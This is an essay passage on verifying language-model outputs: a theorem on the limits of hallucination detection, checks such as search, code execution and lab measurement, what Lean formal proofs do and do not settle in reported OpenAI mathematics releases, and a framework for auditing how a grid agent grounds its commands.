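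Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which language i contains the multiples of i. If K is the even numbers, a model that produces multiples of 4 makes no errors, while one that produces multiples of 3 does. Their statement that no detector works for this list appears to be a slip, because the smallest number among the examples will eventually be i, which identifies the language. The theorem doesn't depend on the illustration.

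The proof shows how a learner could use a working detector to find K. The learner treats each candidate language as if it were a model's output. It drops a candidate when a true statement appears that the candidate lacks, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains all of K plus something false. The earliest remaining candidate on the list is K. Conversely, a learner that has found K can search the model's output for statements outside K.

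By contrast, a detector can succeed for every countable list of languages if the examples include false statements and every example has a correct label. It only has to check whether the model can produce any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear with that label. In the numbered example, if only statements 1 to 3 are true, statement 4 will eventually appear with the label "false", and the detector will find that the model can produce it. But this assumes a lot of outside help, since over time the detector receives the correct label for every statement.

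The impossibility result rules out only a detector that is guaranteed to work, so a method that caught 90 percent of errors on ordinary questions would not contradict it. The theorem also does not establish whether the truths about a subject such as drug doses belong to one of the few lists on which detection from true examples is possible.

The game also differs from ordinary use in several ways. The detector gives one verdict on everything a model can produce, rather than judging a single answer to a prompt. It has unlimited computing power, its examples contain no mistakes, and it never learns whether its current guess is final. It also has to wait for examples, whereas a real verifier can look for information. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need, whether it could cope with wrong labels, and whether it would be easier to detect only that hallucinations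 exceed some threshold.

### Checks that bring in new information

For the misprinted leaflet, a second system could search for the maximum dose without seeing the leaflet or the first answer, then compare the results. If it finds the regulator's record, it can expose the misprint. But if it finds a pharmacy website that copied the leaflet, its agreement adds no evidence that the dose is correct.

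Running code can settle some questions. If a model claims that a program sorts lists correctly, a computer can run the program and compare the output with the right order. Researchers use this method to study models as judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which re-examines claims that models favor their own answers, runs programs to determine which are right and uses exact matching for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. But tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. If one model writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

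When every available text repeats an error, correcting it requires a new measurement. A laboratory can measure how much of a drug a tablet contains, and clinical trials can provide evidence about how much is safe. A language model could propose the measurement and interpret the result, but the instrument supplies information that was in neither the model's weights nor its context. Measurements can also introduce errors, as did the preparation technique that made biologists see mesosomes.

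### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics allows a stricter check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its central program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The kernel doesn't use any information about how anyone found the proof, and the proof is equally valid whether a model recalled it, guessed it or worked backward from the conclusion.

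OpenAI's recent mathematical work shows the value and the limits of this check. On October 6, 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

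OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that the company also revised 14 more. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or correctable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

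Asking another language model doesn't resolve such doubts, because its answer could also be wrong. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results. It called the result "a serious hallucination" that needed a complete expert audit. Only an expert's review or a formal proof could show whether that verdict was right.

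Even when a Lean proof is valid, people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone's definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The formal statement is then easy to prove, because every even number greater than 2 is 1 plus an odd number. Lean will accept the proof, but the actual conjecture remains unproved. People have also helped write formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that OpenAI staff helped write the Lean versions of an earlier set of ten results and took responsibility for their correctness.

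A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument, and mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true still have to check that argument themselves.

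Formal proof also can't establish the facts about the world that it takes as premises. If a calculation starts from the leaflet's incorrect figure of 400 mg, Lean can confirm that every step is valid, but the conclusion will still be wrong.

### Why training retained a mechanism

A model's present behavior also doesn't show why it works as it does. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish what a mechanism contributes now from why training retained it. They use "grounding" to refer to how a symbol such as "cat" can be about cats, not to whether an answer rests on evidence such as a document.

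In this framework, an auditor first declares what the symbols should mean. The auditor then checks whether single symbols and combinations have those meanings, and whether the system can interpret new combinations. The auditor also records whether the mechanisms belong to the system and whether the system learned them. Robustness is only one of the criteria.

The audit was tried on a simple agent that moves around a grid in response to commands such as "red west". The agent succeeded on seven of eight commands, including one of the two withheld from its training. It failed on the other withheld command, "red west", although adding its own interpretations of "red" and "west" would have brought it close enough to the target.

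The robustness test depended heavily on the choice of perturbations. Random changes of a fixed size to the agent's internal state moved its interpretation by 0.095 on average, while the worst change of that size moved it by 0.84. Success required getting within 0.5 of the target, so a test that sampled only random changes could have missed a serious weakness.

To measure what a mechanism M contributes now, they compare the agent's success with the mechanism switched on and off:

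effect of M = P(success | M on) − P(success | M off)

Switching off the agent's processing of the direction word reduced its successes from seven of eight commands to none, an effect of 0.875. This shows that the mechanism contributes to success, but not that training retained it for that reason. Training might have retained it for some other effect that was also rewarded. Researchers could investigate this by retraining the agent with different rewards, or by switching the mechanism off at various stages of training. Quigley and Maynard left the question open for their own agent.

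Training might similarly have kept a component that copies doses from leaflets, either because using the relevant evidence led to right answers or because repeating any number in the context often did. If the leaflet contains only one number, switching the component off would have the same effect in both cases.
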